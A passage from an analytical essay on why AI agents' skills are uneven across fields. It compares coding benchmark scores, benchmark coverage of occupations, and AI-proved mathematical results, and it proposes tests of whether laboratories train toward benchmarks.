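| Model | Basic | Tasteful | Tasteful as a share of basic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% | 28% |
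| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% | 44% |

GPT-5.5 scored highest on passing tests but lowest on the quality of its work. Differences in how easily work can be checked would predict this, since a program can run tests but can't easily judge design. They don't explain why Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 kept so much more of their scores once quality counted. Anthropic may have found a way to train for quality or paid more attention to it when choosing between versions, or the judge may prefer the style of its models. Later that month, Snorkel AI (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5 first on the basic measure with 62.1%, mostly because it was good at investigating and fixing faults.

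The evidence on programming languages is mixed. All the tasks in SWE-bench are in Python, so if benchmark choice explains uneven skills, models should be weaker in other languages. In *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 36% of 60 Python tasks and 15% of 60 tasks in Go, a language common in server software. Several other models also did much worse in Go. But on SWE-Bench Pro, Deng and colleagues found that models generally did better in Go and Python than in JavaScript and TypeScript. Since the results for Go differ between the two tests, the choice of tasks probably matters more than the language.

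A newer model, Claude Fable 5.1, did very well with Ruby on Rails, a web framework that none of the main Python benchmarks cover. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) gave it three attempts at each of 21 tasks, and it succeeded in 58 of the 63 attempts. Twenty-one tasks is a small sample, and Rails is popular enough that models' training data includes a lot of it. Still, a model that could only resolve Python bug reports would not have done this well. Anthropic may have trained the model specifically on Rails tasks, or general coding skill may have carried over.

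### Work that benchmarks leave out

Selective measurement is an explanation about the tests themselves, so researchers can check it without knowing anything about training. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared 43 agent benchmarks with the American labor market in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026). They analyzed a sample of 10,288 of the benchmarks' 72,342 tasks, using a language model to match each one to the occupations and skills in O\*NET, a US government database of jobs. People who checked 90 of the matches agreed with the model about 90% of the time.

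Computing and mathematics dominate the benchmarks but account for 7.6% of employment by the researchers' estimate. Other fields get little attention although people in them also work mostly on computers:

| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

DeepLearning.AI's summary of *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work* adds that management employs about twice as many Americans as computing and mathematics, and that managers' combined pay is more than twice as high. Benchmarks similarly concentrate on a few skills, mainly getting information and working with computers, and hardly cover dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

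The benchmarks therefore give a very incomplete picture of what agents can do. An agent could have become much better at managing a budget in 2026 without scoring higher on any of the 43 tests. But the study counts every example equally, so a shopping test that few people quote has as much influence on the result as SWE-bench. The study also doesn't measure what developers train on.

Wang and colleagues think benchmark builders have followed "methodological convenience", favoring fields where they can state a task in a few sentences and check the answer easily. Environment builders have the same reasons to prefer these fields. If agents turn out to be good at coding and poor at management, this may be because both groups avoided management, which is hard to grade, even if neither copied the other.

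They split recordings of agents' work into steps and used the number of steps to measure a task's complexity. Even in software engineering, success fell sharply as tasks became more complex, while agents could handle more complex tasks in design. This doesn't fit the simple idea that more attention brings more skill, but the comparison is rough because the recordings come from many different agents and benchmarks.

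If selective measurement fully explained the uneven skills, agents would do fairly well on neglected work once somebody tested it. They did not at first on the Remote Labor Index, though the best result rose from six projects in October 2025 to 99 in November 2026. By then developers were quoting the index in their announcements, so either broad environment building or benchmark choice could have produced the rise. Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's tasks are less exposed to this problem, since a laboratory is unlikely to have trained for one small organization's work. Even the newest models fell short on those tasks, so the unevenness is at least partly real.

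### Proofs of open problems

Mathematics is a harder test of whether benchmark choice explains uneven skills. The usual mathematics benchmarks consist of questions with known answers, but AI systems have also solved open problems. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* that in October 2026 an OpenAI system proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is extremely hard. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. The same month, Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, which refutes a widely used assumption about how long a basic logic problem takes to solve. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm with no human input.

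The answers could not have leaked, because nobody had found them yet. Practice on exam questions also seems insufficient to produce a new construction. These proofs are therefore strong evidence against the claim that benchmark choice makes models good only at questions that resemble the tests. They are consistent with a weaker claim, that developers began with competition problems because of the benchmarks and the skill then carried over to research. If that is right, models generalize better within mathematics than Sutskever's first student does, though Sutskever was describing the models of 2025 and the proofs came almost a year later.

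Ease of checking explains the proofs better. OpenAI's proof has a formal version for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. With such a checker, a laboratory can train a model to prove statements without human proofs to compare against, and can run many attempts and keep the one that works. Ease of checking also accounts for METR's November 2026 finding that models were weaker on tasks that require judgment. Building a broad range of training environments could explain the proofs too, if the companies trained models on research mathematics for its own sake.

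Companies announce the conjectures their models prove but seldom the ones they fail to prove, so the known successes are a selected sample. They are also weak evidence of ability in other kinds of work. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well to other abilities. An agent that can settle a famous conjecture but can't do an ordinary office job has more uneven skills than one that can do neither.

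### One task, several purposes

Suppose an environment builder copies a company's expense software and writes 1,000 tasks in which an agent must file an expense report. A program checks whether the right amounts end up in the right places. An AI laboratory buys the tasks because its customers hate filing expenses. It trains its agent on 900 and keeps 100 to measure progress. A year later it publishes the 100 as a benchmark, other companies start quoting their scores on it, and their researchers order more tasks of the same kind.

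For the first laboratory the cause was broad environment building, and for the others it was benchmark choice. The whole plan depended on tasks being easy to check, and nobody outside could see the improvement until the benchmark came out. An observer who looked only at the published scores would find agents that are good at expense reports, a benchmark about expense reports, and training that closely resembles the benchmark, but couldn't tell which came first.

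Barber and Denain explain that a laboratory can use the same environment for reinforcement learning, for benchmarking, or to generate successful attempts for a model to imitate. An employee of one startup estimated that customers asked for environments for training 10 to 20 times as often as for benchmarking. One researcher thought the best people to build training tasks were probably those "who create benchmarks that actually get used". A laboratory that hires them will get environments that resemble benchmarks even if it isn't trying to raise a particular score.

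Companies also pay a lot for coding agents, which may explain both why coding benchmarks are prominent and why laboratories train on coding. Agents' skills would then match the benchmarks even if researchers ignored benchmark scores.

### What the laboratories know

The most useful evidence would be a list of a model's training environments by subject, with the date each was added. Researchers could then look for skills that improved after such training even though no public benchmark covered them, which would support the view that laboratories build environments for a broad range of skills. They could also check whether orders for a type of task jumped soon after a benchmark for it became popular. Laboratories are unlikely to publish such a list. Barber and Denain found that laboratories build some environments themselves partly to keep their training priorities confidential, and that even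 the startups selling environments to laboratories often don't know how they are used.

Labs also have scores for many internal versions of each model on tests that outsiders never see. If the version that scored highest on SWE-Bench Pro was usually also the best on the lab's private set of customer tasks, aiming at the benchmark did little harm. If different versions were often best on the two tests, the lab had to choose between them, and its choice would show how much it valued the public score.

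Outsiders could test whether developers train for a benchmark's format. They could write a set of problems in two forms, for instance as bug reports with hidden tests and as vague requests from a user who answers questions, then publish half of the bug reports as a benchmark and keep everything else private. If later models improved equally on all of it, the format would matter little. If they improved on both the published and the private bug reports but much less on the requests, that would be good evidence of training for the format, though developers might have favored bug reports because they are easier to grade. To separate those two causes, the researchers would need a second set that is just as easy to grade and that nobody publishes in any form.
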